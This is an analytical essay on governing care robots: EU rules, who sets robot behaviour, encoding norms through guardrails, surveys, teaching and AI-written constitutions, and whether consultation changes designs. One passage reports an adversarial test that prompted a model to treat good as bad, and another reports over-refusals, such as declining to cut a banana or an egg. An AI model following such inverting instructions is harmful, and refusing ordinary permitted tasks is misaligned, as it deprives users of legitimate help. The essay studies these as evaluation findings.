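A company that sells an ordinary care robot in December 2026 must therefore follow the Machinery Directive, the GDPR and the parts of the AI Act already in force, but it does not yet have to meet detailed requirements for high-risk AI. The Commission must add these to the Machinery Regulation in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements and provide a consistent level of protection.

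Medical devices stay under the AI Act's direct requirements, so two similar robots could come under different rules if only one counts as a medical device. From December 2027, a dressing robot that reads a user's face for signs of distress may also fall under the rules on emotion recognition, even though it counts as machinery.

For machinery, the new requirements will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component or is itself the product. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that only assists the user or adds convenience does not perform a safety function. Software that stops a robot's arm before it hits someone would count, and a meal reminder normally would not. Fall detection is less clear. The provider determines the intended purpose and might describe fall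 detection as a convenience, but a regulator could reply that its failure leaves people who fall without help.

The Machinery Regulation has a category for autonomous mobile machinery. Van der Schoor and colleagues explain that manufacturers will have to assess and prevent hazards from close contact, including where people merely share a space with the machine. The Regulation also requires human oversight but is vague about when and how, which is awkward for a robot that works where no technical staff are present. A care home, for example, has to decide for itself who watches the robot at night.

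Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that moving machinery out of the AI Act leaves such protections uncertain until 2028. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

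Their point about timing is weaker than it looks, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028 for products that stayed under the AI Act. Keeping machinery there would not by itself have protected the forklift driver any sooner. General safety law also continues to apply, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes. Their worry about content is stronger, because nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry the requirements over. The Omnibus requires the Commission to consult, including at expert level, as it prepares them. That consultation is probably the best opportunity for care workers and residents' groups to influence this part of the law.

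### Six decisions about a care robot

None of these laws determines whether a robot knocks on a bedroom door or how loudly it speaks. The table shows one way a care home and its supplier might assign six decisions.

| Decision | Main level | Reason | What others still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot has a camera | Organisation, within data-protection law | It films staff and visitors who did not choose it, and all residents share the same hardware | Each resident can close a shutter in their own room |
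| How hard it may press against someone before it stops | Law and standards | Anyone nearby could suffer a lasting injury, and finding a safe limit takes medical and engineering tests | The home can set a lower limit |
| Whether it calls an ambulance for someone who does not respond | Sector, through care regulators and medical bodies | A mistake can be fatal, the person cannot answer, and staff who change jobs need to know what to expect | Residents can record their wishes in advance |
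| When it may drive through the lounge | Local community | Everyone in the room has to live with one timetable, and they can change it next week | Staff can override it in an emergency |
| How it shows which way it is about to move | Design team | The options depend on its wheels, lights and software, and the team can test and revise them | Residents try out the signals and can reject them |
| How loud its voice is | Individual user | The resident knows what she can hear and can change it at once | The home sets a maximum for shared spaces and for the night |

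The decision about whether to have a camera is the hardest to assign. Residents who fear falling may badly want one, while a nurse may object to working under it all day. The organisation has the authority to decide for the whole building, but it benefits if a camera lets it employ fewer night staff. It should therefore consult residents, staff and relatives before it buys the robot, and publish the reasons for its decision. In a private home, the person who lives there could decide, but a visiting cleaner would still need some legal protection.

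Calinescu and colleagues found that a rule meant to respect refusals also stopped ALMI from calling an ambulance for an unconscious person. If each care home wrote its own version of the rule, each could repeat the mistake. A sector body could correct it for all of them at once, but any mistake it made would also affect every home.

### The case against fixed levels

Moving a decision to another level doesn't help people who are outvoted at every level. Suppose a robot gives its alarms only by voice, and 10% of people are deaf in the home, in the company that runs the home and in the country. In a home with 30 residents, the deaf residents lose a vote on adding flashing lights by 27 to 3 if everyone else wants to save the money, and they would also lose in the company or the country if people voted the same way there. *A/IS culture and context* says that designers must identify the norms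 of vulnerable and underrepresented groups as well as those of the dominant one. That would give the three residents a say, but the majority could still outvote them.

They need a protection that doesn't depend on votes, such as a legal right to an alarm they can perceive, which a higher level can provide even when a local majority is hostile. *A/IS culture and context* states that universal human rights must limit which norms designers implement, and that a community may sometimes have to accept a system that favours international law over racist or sexist local practices.

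But the same guidance also puts community norms above an individual user's preferences. This rightly prevents a user from having the robot insult people. If designers applied the hierarchy without the limit that human rights place on it, the robot would also, wrongly, stop referring to two married men as husbands because their neighbours objected.

Another objection is that small, personal settings can have public effects. If a resident who is hard of hearing turns up her robot's voice, people in the corridor can hear which medicine she takes. *A/IS culture and context* uses how often a robot checks on someone as an example of a private choice, but if most residents choose hourly checks, the home may decide that it needs fewer night staff, and residents who wanted a person to look in will lose out. A few centimetres of clearance may seem to affect only the comfort of a car's passengers, but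 cyclists will notice when thousands of cars have the same setting.

Whoever assigns decisions to these levels has a good deal of power. A robot company could make the decisions about the camera by itself and then invite residents to choose a voice and a colour, much as the project groups at the Örebro repair shop discussed only technical details. Participants should therefore see the whole list of decisions, including those that others will make, and be able to challenge who makes each one.

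A home can also treat the levels as provisional by recording who made each decision and why, and reviewing those that draw complaints from people who had no part in them. *A/IS culture and context* recommends that designers consult users and community representatives before a system changes its norms, and suggests that a representative panel could decide on changes the system proposes. A care home doesn't need such an elaborate process to set the volume of a robot's voice. If a resident complains that she can hear the robot through the wall talking about her neighbour's tablets, staff can ask both residents to agree on a volume, or have the robot show the medicine's name on its screen.

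## Putting the agreed behaviour into the robot

Suppose the resident and her neighbour agree that the robot should show the name of a medicine on its screen and never say it aloud. Someone then has to put this agreement into the robot. An engineer could write a rule that stops the robot from saying the name. The engineer could also survey residents about similar situations and have the robot follow their answers, let a nurse correct the robot while it works, or add a sentence to the instructions given to the AI model that runs it.

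| Route | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced rules | Rules that stakeholders have agreed, in a formal language | Software that watches events and requires or blocks actions |
| Survey answers | People's judgements about described situations | A behaviour for each situation, or a model that predicts one |
| Teaching on site | An expert's choices and corrections while the robot works | A learned policy, which selects an action for each situation |
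| Written instructions | Sentences in ordinary language | Text that an AI model reads before it judges or chooses an action |

### Guardrails that enforce written rules

A guardrail is software that runs alongside a robot's main program, detects events named in the SLEEC rules, and requires or blocks actions accordingly. Calinescu and colleagues describe guardrails for their home-care robot, ALMI. Because guardrails are separate from the main program, engineers could update them after a change in emergency procedures without fully retraining the robot. The researchers also want to use the rules to shape the training data, which would include labelled examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour, such as falls with and without the user's assent. They do not measure how well this plan works.

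One of these guardrails, if programmed as described, would bring back a fault the researchers had already fixed. They had changed their rule about falls so that an unconscious person's lack of assent no longer blocks a call for help. But the guardrail for this rule blocks the call unless the person assents or something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm. The description is probably only a loose summary, but programmers often work from summaries.

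*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents a working enforcement system called SLEEC@run.time. The example is a humanoid robot that leads patients with diabetes through exercises in a rehabilitation centre and helps them keep to a diet. A monitoring program turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". A second program checks these conditions against the rules and works out what the robot has to do. A third turns the result into tasks, which take priority over the robot's existing plans. The team can load new rules while the robot is running.

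The researchers wrote nine rules and generated 750 test cases by setting the conditions at random. In every case, the system chose the action that the rules required. Each choice took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104, which is short enough to go unnoticed in a conversation. In further tests with artificial rules, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but sets of about 300 clauses still took less than 300 milliseconds.

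The perfect score shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are good, because the researchers derived the expected answers from those rules. The test program also supplied the conditions directly, so the system did not have to detect with a camera that a patient had stopped exercising. The researchers then tried one rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, whose software does not yet handle the rules' time limits.

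That rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The three exceptions are for a patient who has done too few repetitions, one the robot has already encouraged, and one with a physical problem caused by the exercises. The researchers read "unless" to mean that each exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply.

| Patient who has stopped exercising | What the robot does |
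|---|---|
| Did every repetition and feels fine | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Did every repetition and has a physical problem | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Did too few, has a physical problem and has had no encouragement yet | Encourages the patient |
| Did too few, has a physical problem and has already had encouragement | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

The researchers intended the robot to try encouragement before it checked for physical problems, so that it would not interrupt sessions unnecessarily. They say the robot's main program should deal with severe problems. But a woman who finishes every repetition on a sore knee gets another exercise, and that response would pass the 750 tests. The four academics who reviewed the rules had all published on SLEEC methods. A physiotherapist or a patient would probably have asked what the robot should do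 when someone completes an exercise in pain.

When an engineer turns a rule into code, some details can also end up only in the code. Another of the nine rules applies when a room is "too warm", which the code defines as 26 °C or more. A patient who reads only the rule doesn't see that number and so cannot object to it.

### Checking a design before the robot runs it

Guardrails act while the robot is working, but engineers can also check a design in advance. They draw the robot's behaviour as a formal diagram, and software compares it with the rules. Calinescu and colleagues do this with RoboChart, a diagram language for robots. If the design can break a rule, the software produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the violation.

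In their example, the engineers have accidentally given ALMI's current task priority over emergencies. The robot tells the user that it is time to eat and goes to fetch ingredients. The user falls, but the robot keeps fetching them for three minutes, then takes another two to confirm that the user agrees to a call. It therefore calls for help five minutes after the fall, although the rule allows only four.

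From the counterexample, the engineers can see that the robot was late and work out when it should have stopped its task. If the robot always needs two minutes to ask for and receive assent, it must abandon its task within two minutes of the fall. A tester who staged falls only while the robot was idle would never have seen the delay.

The same check would catch the badly described guardrail if the engineers included it in their diagram. The repaired rule requires a call within four minutes when someone doesn't respond, and the software would find a sequence in which no call is made.

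However, the check covers the diagram, not the physical robot. If the camera fails to recognise a person on the floor, the event "human on floor" never occurs in the software, so the rule never applies. Calinescu and colleagues point out that existing tools can translate a checked diagram into code, which removes one opportunity for error. Engineers still have to connect a word such as "assent" to something the robot can hear, and decide how long the answer remains valid, since a person's consent may last for weeks while the robot's sensors update several times a second.

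### Learning from survey answers

People often find it easier to judge a particular situation than to write a rule. A survey can collect these judgements from many people, including those who have no time for workshops.

The Open Roboethics initiative, a group that involves the public in questions about robots, tried this with a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot had to share an elevator with people, and it could wait for the next one, ask to come in, or drive in without asking. Eight respondents considered 12 scenarios and four possible behaviours, and the initiative based the PR2's behaviour on their answers.

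A pilot of this size can show that a team is able to get from a questionnaire to a moving robot, but it provides very little evidence of what the public wants. Suppose each respondent chooses one of the four behaviours in each scenario, and five of the eight choose the same one. The share of the wider population that would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 91% (the 95% confidence interval). With 100 respondents, a similar result would narrow this to roughly 52% to 72%.

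Agreement can even appear by chance. If eight people chose among four behaviours at random, at least half of them would settle on the same one about 45% of the time. Across 12 scenarios, that would produce five or six cases of apparent agreement. A team that programmed the most popular behaviour in each scenario could not tell from these choices alone which agreement was real. To check, it could ask more people, or ask the same people twice.

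The team must also decide what the robot does in a scenario outside the twelve in the survey, such as meeting a mother with a pram. If the robot only looks up survey answers, it will have none for this case. A model trained on the answers will produce one, perhaps by treating the pram like a heavy box. But respondents might have had different reasons for letting each person go first, and multiple-choice answers do not record them. Asking for reasons, as the N-Reasons surveys did, would help engineers judge whether an answer applies to a new scenario.

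### Identifying norms and teaching them

While a survey like this starts with the robot's options, Malle and colleagues first ask people in the community which norms apply in a given scene. They score each action in a context from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), which gives a teacher a specific value to set and correct.

A hospital could use this approach for the elevator by asking staff, patients and visitors what someone in the robot's position should do in each likely context. Entering might score 0.5 if the elevator is empty and close to 0 if a nurse is bringing in a patient on a bed. If the robot later drives in behind a visitor who is crying, a nurse can tell it not to, and an engineer can add that context and give entering a low score.

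As with the missed dose, an average can hide a disagreement. If half the staff think the robot must give way to a visitor and half think it must not, because it is carrying urgent medicine, giving way gets an average score of 0.5, the same as an action everyone considers optional. The individual answers would show that the context is too broad and that the robot needs separate scores for urgent and routine deliveries.

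The robot also has to work out what prompted the nurse's correction. "Not now" could refer to the crying visitor, the late hour or the robot's noisy motor. A robot that guessed wrong might stop using the elevator at night. To avoid this, the robot could state the norm it has inferred, such as "I should wait when a visitor is upset", so that the nurse can correct it before the robot applies it to anyone else.

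### Teaching a robot while it works

Some experts can't easily explain what they do. Therapists, for example, often respond to a client's mood without following a rule they could state. *LEADOR* addresses this by having an expert teach the robot where it will work, with the people it is meant to serve.

The method has five stages. Researchers and experts first study the setting and define the problem. In the second stage, they design the interaction and choose a robot. In the third, they decide what the robot can sense and do, and design the tools for teaching it. In the fourth, engineers build the system. In the fifth, the expert controls the robot during real sessions while software learns from the expert's choices. The software suggests actions, which the expert can accept or reject. These suggestions also show the expert what the robot has learned, and the expert decides when it is ready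 to work alone.

Two earlier projects provided the basis for the method.

| | School tutor | Gym coach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | NAO, a small humanoid | Pepper, a larger humanoid on wheels |
| Task | Commenting while children aged 8 to 10 play a game about food chains | Coaching people through a running programme of 27 sessions |
| Who designed it | Researchers | Researchers and a fitness instructor, in six meetings totalling about 12.5 hours |
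| Who taught it | A psychologist | The same fitness instructor |
| Teaching | 25 children | 151 sessions |
| Comparison | 75 children in all, with a passive, a supervised or an autonomous robot | 32 sessions with the taught robot working autonomously and 49 with a robot that followed fixed rules |
| Duration | Several months in two schools | 9 to 12 weeks, with 10 participants |

In the schools, the autonomous robot used its different actions about as often as the psychologist had. It also picked up some of her timing, such as congratulating a child about two seconds after an animal in the game had eaten. This shows that the robot learned to act like the psychologist who taught it, but not that children learned more.

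The gym study is a better test of teaching as a way to turn expertise into robot behaviour, because the fixed rules also drew on the instructor's knowledge. The taught robot behaved better than the one that followed the rules, and it varied its behaviour between participants, as the instructor had done. But the study had only 10 participants and one instructor, so another instructor might have taught the robot less well or written better rules.

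Teaching the robot also let the instructor change the plan partway through. As the runs got harder, he asked for a cool-down walk at the end of each session. Engineers added it to the programme, and he taught the robot how to coach people through it. A team that had finished its specification months earlier might have refused the change.

In both projects, the teachers were still rejecting many of the robot's suggestions when the teaching ended. Yet they judged its behaviour to be good once it acted autonomously. Perhaps they had been rejecting acceptable actions because they preferred others. The gym instructor said something similar: Pepper's suggestions were not always what he would say, but that did not make them wrong. Or the teachers may have become less critical once they no longer had to approve each action. Until researchers know which explanation is right, a low rejection rate may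 be a poor test of whether a robot is ready, and a teacher's later approval may be too generous.

*LEADOR* raises the possibility that the robot's suggestions, in turn, affected what the teachers chose. A busy instructor who accepts a reasonable suggestion teaches the robot to make it again, even if he would never have thought of it himself.

The people the robots served had much less influence than the teachers. Neither the children nor the runners helped design the robots, and the runners did not know how much the instructor was controlling Pepper. *LEADOR* acknowledges that target users were not involved in the design and suggests that an older person at home could teach their own care robot. For the medicine announcements, this would let the resident correct the robot each time it spoke too freely, though her neighbour would also need some way to correct it.

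### Written instructions for large AI models

Many newer robots rely on large AI models that can interpret images and follow instructions in ordinary language, so a team can give the robot the agreed norms as a page of text instead of translating each one into code.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a text a constitution. Before the robot carries out an instruction, an AI model receives the constitution, a camera image and a description of the situation, and judges whether the instruction violates the constitution. It can also give a reason, cite the relevant rule and suggest a safer action. For example, if someone tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the model cites a rule about fire hazards and suggests turning off the stove first.

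The Google DeepMind researchers had AI models write most of the rules. They started with ordinary images from homes and offices. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edited the image to show it. Gemini then wrote situations and instructions to fit the edited image, and rules to prevent harm. One rule forbids the robot to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

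Software merged these rules into constitutions, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones. It then amended some of them by repeatedly generating a case in which a rule gave a bad result and rewriting the rule. For example, a rule against injuring people might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the software changed it to allow for minimising harm.

The researchers compared the models' judgements with human votes on whether instructions were desirable. They repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution. This imitates a model that an attacker has compromised. The table shows some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

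| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement after the hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines titled "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules drawn from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules drawn from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

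The researchers' headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the last two numbers in the bottom row. In normal use, the longest constitution raised agreement by only about four percentage points compared with no constitution, and a two-line constitution did slightly better. The longest constitution helped most when the model had received hostile instructions, but in that case the comparison with no constitution is uneven, because the researchers asked the model without a constitution whether an instruction was undesirable, and the hostile prompt directly reverses that question.

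An agreement rate of 87.7% also means that the model disagreed with people on about one instruction in eight. This rate isn't comparable with the perfect score of SLEEC@run.time, which measures how well the enforcement system matched its own rules. The AI model had to match people's judgements of situations that were new to it. Nobody has measured how often people would agree with the nine rehabilitation rules.

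### Who wrote the instructions

AI models, rather than the people who would live or work with the robots, wrote the rules in these constitutions, and people's votes were used to test them. Sermanet and colleagues say that humans should review and edit a constitution before using it, and that voters should represent the people it will affect. They leave that work to whoever deploys the robot, and describe their own constitutions as suitable only for research.

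A general constitution leaves much of the original problem unsolved. One generated rule, "I should respect the privacy and property of others," states a value without the norms and requirements that a team would normally derive from it. The AI model has to decide on the spot whether respecting Mr A's privacy means looking away while he undresses or just not storing the pictures. Another rule requires the robot to obtain consent before any action, which would soon tire a resident who had to approve each step of making a cup of tea.

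In live trials, the model did not allow someone to cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. It also rejected cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers treat the banana case as a failure of common sense and the egg case as a moral question on which people disagree. Neither vegan households nor hotel kitchens took part in writing the model's rule about eggs, though they might reasonably want different ones.

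Google DeepMind's later work concentrates on physical safety. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, introduced the second version of the company's benchmark, which tests whether models recognise danger and stay within limits on a particular robot's force and reach. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, every leading model of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated at least 30% of the constraints when it also had to reason about physics and images.

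In July 2026, the company released Gemini Robotics 2. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a further benchmark that tests whether the model planning a robot's actions refuses unsafe ones and asks for human help when it is unsure. Parada says this model is Google's best so far at following safety constraints and can stop a robot when someone comes too close. Parada does not say who chose the constraints, and mentions no consultation with people who would share a room with the robot.

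These tests are useful, but they mostly concern harms that nearly everyone wants to avoid. *ARC* argues that they cannot establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A model could pass all of them and still announce a resident's medicine to everyone in the corridor. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about an earlier version of the models, also warns that stopping for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated function and that users are responsible for safe operation. A care home that buys such a robot is therefore both free to write its own instructions for the robot and responsible for doing so.

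### Inspecting and changing the result

A resident who disagrees with the robot's behaviour needs to find out why it behaves that way and get someone to change it.

| Route | How a resident could inspect the result | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced rules | She can read the rules, but definitions such as "too warm" may be in the code | An engineer edits a rule, and software searches for new conflicts |
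| Survey answers | She can read a list of situations and behaviours, but not a model trained on them | The team asks more people, or adds a situation |
| Teaching on site | She can watch the robot, and the teacher can see its suggestions | The teacher corrects it during a session |
| Written instructions | She can read a short text and ask the model which sentence it applied | Anyone with access edits a sentence |

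Written instructions are the easiest to change. The home could add "Show the names of medicines on the screen and never say them aloud" in a minute. But if a resident is blind, the new sentence might conflict with an older one about communicating clearly, and the model would then resolve the conflict in a way that nobody had chosen. Sermanet and colleagues leave a full search for conflicts between rules to future work. With SLEEC rules, software could find the conflict before the robot met the resident, provided that someone had recorded her need for spoken information.

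The constitution with the best average score is about 50,000 words long, assuming about six characters a word, and would take a resident more than three hours to read. The 32 rules from science fiction scored only two percentage points lower on average and would take about ten minutes. The shorter text is the better choice for a care home because staff and residents can discuss it line by line.

Easy editing also creates a security problem. A relative who wanted to know about every missed dose could quietly add a sentence telling the robot to report them. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that robots regularly compare their constitution with an official copy. The home would also have to record who changed the official copy and why.

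Teaching is the most natural way to change small things, such as when to encourage someone or how long to wait for an answer. It is a poor way to guarantee how the robot will behave, because nobody can inspect the learned policy and confirm that a correction will always hold. The nurse can correct the robot each time it says the name of a medicine and still not be sure that it will never do so again.

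A home could therefore combine the routes. SLEEC@run.time can enforce rules on a robot however the robot chooses its ordinary actions, including by machine learning. A nurse could teach the robot when and how to remind each resident, while a rule stops it from saying the names of medicines aloud. For the blind resident, the rule could allow the robot to say the name through headphones.

The neighbours can test the result without reading any of this. One of them takes her tablets while the other listens through the wall. If they repeat the test 30 times under typical conditions and never hear the name of a medicine, they can be 95% confident that the robot names one in fewer than one reminder in ten. That may be good enough for a learned policy that still makes occasional mistakes. With a guardrail, identical conditions should always give the same result, so the neighbours would learn more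 by varying the test, such as by asking the robot to repeat itself or having a visitor ask which tablets it has brought.

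## Whether stakeholder input changes the robot that is built

The neighbours who didn't want to hear about each other's tablets could check the result by listening through the wall. The effect of most consultations is harder to trace. A workshop may produce a list of values that a report then repeats, while the robot behaves much as it would have without the workshop. Showing that input mattered requires finding a difference in the robot and giving a good reason to think that it came from the participants.

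Stakeholder input has sometimes changed the robot. The gym instructor got a cool-down walk added to Pepper's programme, and Mr A's case led developers to avoid storing images. But researchers choose which cases to publish, so a few successes are weak evidence of how often consultation works. Reviews of many projects, and researchers' accounts of what went wrong in their own, are more informative.

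### Five limits in a farm robot project

In *A robot with human values*, Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues (2025) applied value-sensitive design to a robotic system for farming and food production, then assessed what the method had added. They concluded that it gave the technical researchers a broader view of non-technical requirements. This helps because engineers who have never considered farm workers' privacy are unlikely to write a requirement that protects it. But a broader view changes the robot only if the engineers act on it.

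The study also identifies five factors that limited the method. The table illustrates them with an imaginary robot that picks tomatoes in a greenhouse and films the people working beside it.

| Limiting factor | How it could keep the workers' input out of the robot |
|---|---|
| The method is unclear about conflicting values | Workers want privacy, the grower wants video of damaged fruit, and the team has no agreed way to choose |
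| The best time to use it is unclear | Before there is a prototype, workers can't tell what would bother them; afterwards, moving the camera is expensive |
| It is less effective when another company develops the technology | The camera's supplier has never met the workers and follows a contract that doesn't mention them |
| It does not account for how values depend on time and context | Workers accept filming during a trial, but object when the grower starts using the video to compare their speed |
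| Putting values into practice is difficult | The team's plan says "respect workers", and nobody knows what to test |

Giesbers and colleagues attribute all five factors to the nature of value-sensitive design, but outsourcing would be a problem for any method. A supplier that ignores a list of values would probably ignore a union agreement too, unless its contract required compliance. Values hierarchies and SLEEC rules help somewhat with conflicts and with putting values into practice, but not if the supplier never receives them.

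Outsourcing matters especially for care homes, because a home that buys a finished robot has outsourced almost all of the design. The home could write residents' requirements into the purchase contract, with a test that the robot must pass before the home pays. One farm project cannot show how common these obstacles are, but the wider reviews suggest that some of them are not unusual.

### What reviewers counted

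Stakeholder input can still change a design if the team repeats its conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed 17 value sensitive design projects from the literature of 1996 to 2016. According to Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, only four of the 17 explicitly reported repeating any of the investigations. The technical investigations rarely relied on stakeholders' input, and researchers usually interpreted the earlier findings themselves, without standard criteria. In their 2023 review, Gerdes and Frandsen also found that researchers often neglected the technical investigations.

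Cociancig and Heuer examined 37 studies that applied value-sensitive design to AI, including drones, vehicles and chatbots. Thirty-four included a conceptual investigation, and 21 (57%) included all three kinds of investigation: conceptual, empirical and technical. They could not confirm from these figures that researchers neglected technical work on AI. However, most of the technical investigations involved translating values into design requirements, which a researcher can do without changing a machine.

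Only one of the 37 studies Cociancig and Heuer reviewed reported repeating a design phase. Researchers probably revised their designs more often than this suggests, because they may repeat work without reporting it. Cociancig and Heuer also describe several studies in which researchers refined prototypes after feedback from users or designers, and they excluded studies that modified value-sensitive design, some of which may have been more practical. But other researchers collected feedback on a prototype and left the redesign for future work, so their participants influenced a recommendation at most.

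Most of the values in the 37 studies came from literature or from the researchers' own ethical framework. Stakeholders sometimes joined later, in focus groups or interviews that checked whether the values were relevant to them. Autonomy appeared in 17 studies and privacy in 15. If a team already intended to protect privacy before consulting stakeholders, a privacy feature in the finished product is poor evidence that stakeholders influenced the design.

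*The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that people had used at home. Most of the robots were expensive and humanlike, and most of the users were older adults. The users had rarely helped design the robots, and the reviewers judged that stakeholders had too little part in design and implementation. They excluded research conducted before a robot was designed, so they may have missed some earlier consultation. Even so, their findings suggest that most people who receive a healthcare robot at home get one designed without input from people like them.

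### Choosing the robot first

One common reason stakeholder input doesn't change the robot is that the team already has one. Carros, Störzinger and colleagues followed eight German research projects for three years (*Ethical, Legal & Participatory Concerns in the Development of Human-Robot Interaction*, 2022). The robots included a two-armed machine for serving drinks in nursing homes, a shopping assistant, and a robotic arm for handing filled cups and knives to people with impaired vision.

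All eight projects involved users, but the teams disagreed about when to start. Some consulted users early, while the design was still easy to change. Others thought that users with only an early idea of the robot would expect too much of it. Teams that had bought a ready-made robot found early consultation useful for deciding what it should do, but not for choosing its more concrete features.

This is a sensible use of participants' time once a team owns the robot, but by then its height, reach and camera positions are already fixed. A resident who objects to the camera can't exchange the robot for one without it, though she can still ask for it to bring drinks instead of medicine.

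Buying a robot can be reasonable, since a care home can't build one and a commercial model may be more reliable than a prototype. Before buying, the home could show residents and staff several machines, along with a way to meet the same need without a robot, and ask which features would make them refuse each option.

Two of the German projects used the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person controls a robot that appears to act by itself. The operator sees immediately how people react and can try something different. This lets participants affect the robot's behaviour before engineers spend months automating it, but it doesn't help anyone who objects to the hardware.

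A company that makes robots has a reason to find uses for them. Researchers at Naver Labs, which develops robotic platforms, wrote *Ethical Design of a Robot Platform for Disabled Employees*. They describe the pressure to put their own technology at the centre of any solution and to assume that bringing in a robot would be good. Disclosing this helps readers judge the work, but participants still can't choose a better rota or an extra colleague if the project can only deliver a robot.

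### When managers speak for employees

The Naver project also shows how input can be lost before anyone writes a requirement. The researchers worked with a Korean company that employs more than 200 people with developmental disabilities in businesses such as a bakery, a print shop and a flower shop. The company divides the work into simple, repetitive tasks, and managers without disabilities do or closely supervise most of the complex ones. The researchers wanted to design a robot that would improve the employees' experience of work and that the company could realistically introduce within one or two years.

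Two researchers observed the company for three days and interviewed its chief executive, managers and educational team, who do the work of a human resources department. They also watched the employees at work, but they faced a language barrier, and managers were reluctant to let employees take part directly in the design. The researchers therefore had to make design decisions on the employees' behalf. They used stories about possible futures to bring out different stakeholders' concerns and arrived at an agreed scenario, which nobody had put into practice when the paper was published.

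The managers had good reasons to be cautious, since taking part in research can carry risks and they were responsible for the employees' wellbeing. They also saw speaking for the employees as part of their job. But managers can misjudge what employees want. A woman in the flower shop might enjoy preparing the same arrangement every day, while her manager sees the robot as a welcome relief from repetition. Even if the researchers recorded the manager's view accurately, they could build a robot that makes her day worse.

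Employees might have been able to take part more fully with photographs instead of long interviews, a supporter of their choice, and an easy way to stop. A team that doesn't make accommodations like these should label the resulting requirements as the managers', so that nobody later mistakes them for what the employees asked for.

Direct access to stakeholders doesn't guarantee frank answers either. Carros and colleagues report that some participants in the German projects were too polite to criticise the robots. Care residents tended to describe their encounters with a robot positively, but care workers gave a different account of what the residents had liked and disliked about the same encounters. The problem was worse when a care home chose the participants.

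The researchers recommend building trust and making clear that criticism is welcome. Yet they found that participants who got to know them became more likely to give positive opinions to avoid offending them. A team could have someone outside the project collect criticism, or ask residents to compare two versions of the robot, since stating a preference is less awkward than telling a designer that the robot is annoying. The team could also record how often residents use the robot when no researcher is present.

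Participants leave, especially in care settings, where people fall ill or staff change jobs. Carros and colleagues warn that their replacements may have completely different ideas and requirements. A design team that follows only the newest group can erase the earlier group's influence without noticing. The team should therefore record the reasons for each requirement and ask new participants about them before changing the requirement.

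### Missing skill and missing authority

Engineers may not use stakeholder input even when it is frank and well recorded. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) reports that technical staff often can't tell how to use the results of co-design. Someone has to translate the results first, and some engineers come to see co-design as a burden on top of their usual work. *Practitioner-oriented Conceptualization of the three VSD Investigation Types* (van Grondelle, Smit and colleagues, 2026) adds that value-sensitive design is hard to apply because the boundaries between its three types of investigation are unclear.

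Landuyt argues that engineers who build care robots have the "moral will" to do right by patients but lack the "moral skill", because they have no tools for turning care values into technical decisions. Landuyt interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers and developed such tools, including the values hierarchy for the TIAGo robot. The participating engineers said the tools helped them organise knowledge they already had but had never written down.

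This is better evidence that stakeholder input is hard to translate into technical requirements than that companies are generally willing to try, because a robotics company that lets a student examine its ethics is probably more willing than most. Engineers may also lack the authority to make changes they know how to make. For example, an engineer may know how to lower a camera so that it can't see over a bathroom door, but be unable to do it because a manager has already ordered 50 robots.

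Landuyt then had 20 people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, compare robot behaviours, and found that they judged the same behaviour differently in different care settings. A requirement that reflects what people in a hospital want may therefore be wrong for a nursing home. The same dependence on context limited the farm project. It means that someone who can translate values into requirements has to be available wherever the robot is used, as well as at the company that designed it.

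### After the funding ends

The German projects each lasted three to three and a half years. According to Carros and colleagues, people in such projects make a robot part of their daily routine, but it often stops working when the project ends because there is no money or staff to maintain it. Participants may have had real influence on a robot they can no longer use, and the experience may put them off joining another project.

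The projects had two main ways to prevent this. Some included a company that would develop and sell the robot afterwards. Others published their results, sometimes with open-source software, so that someone else could continue the work.

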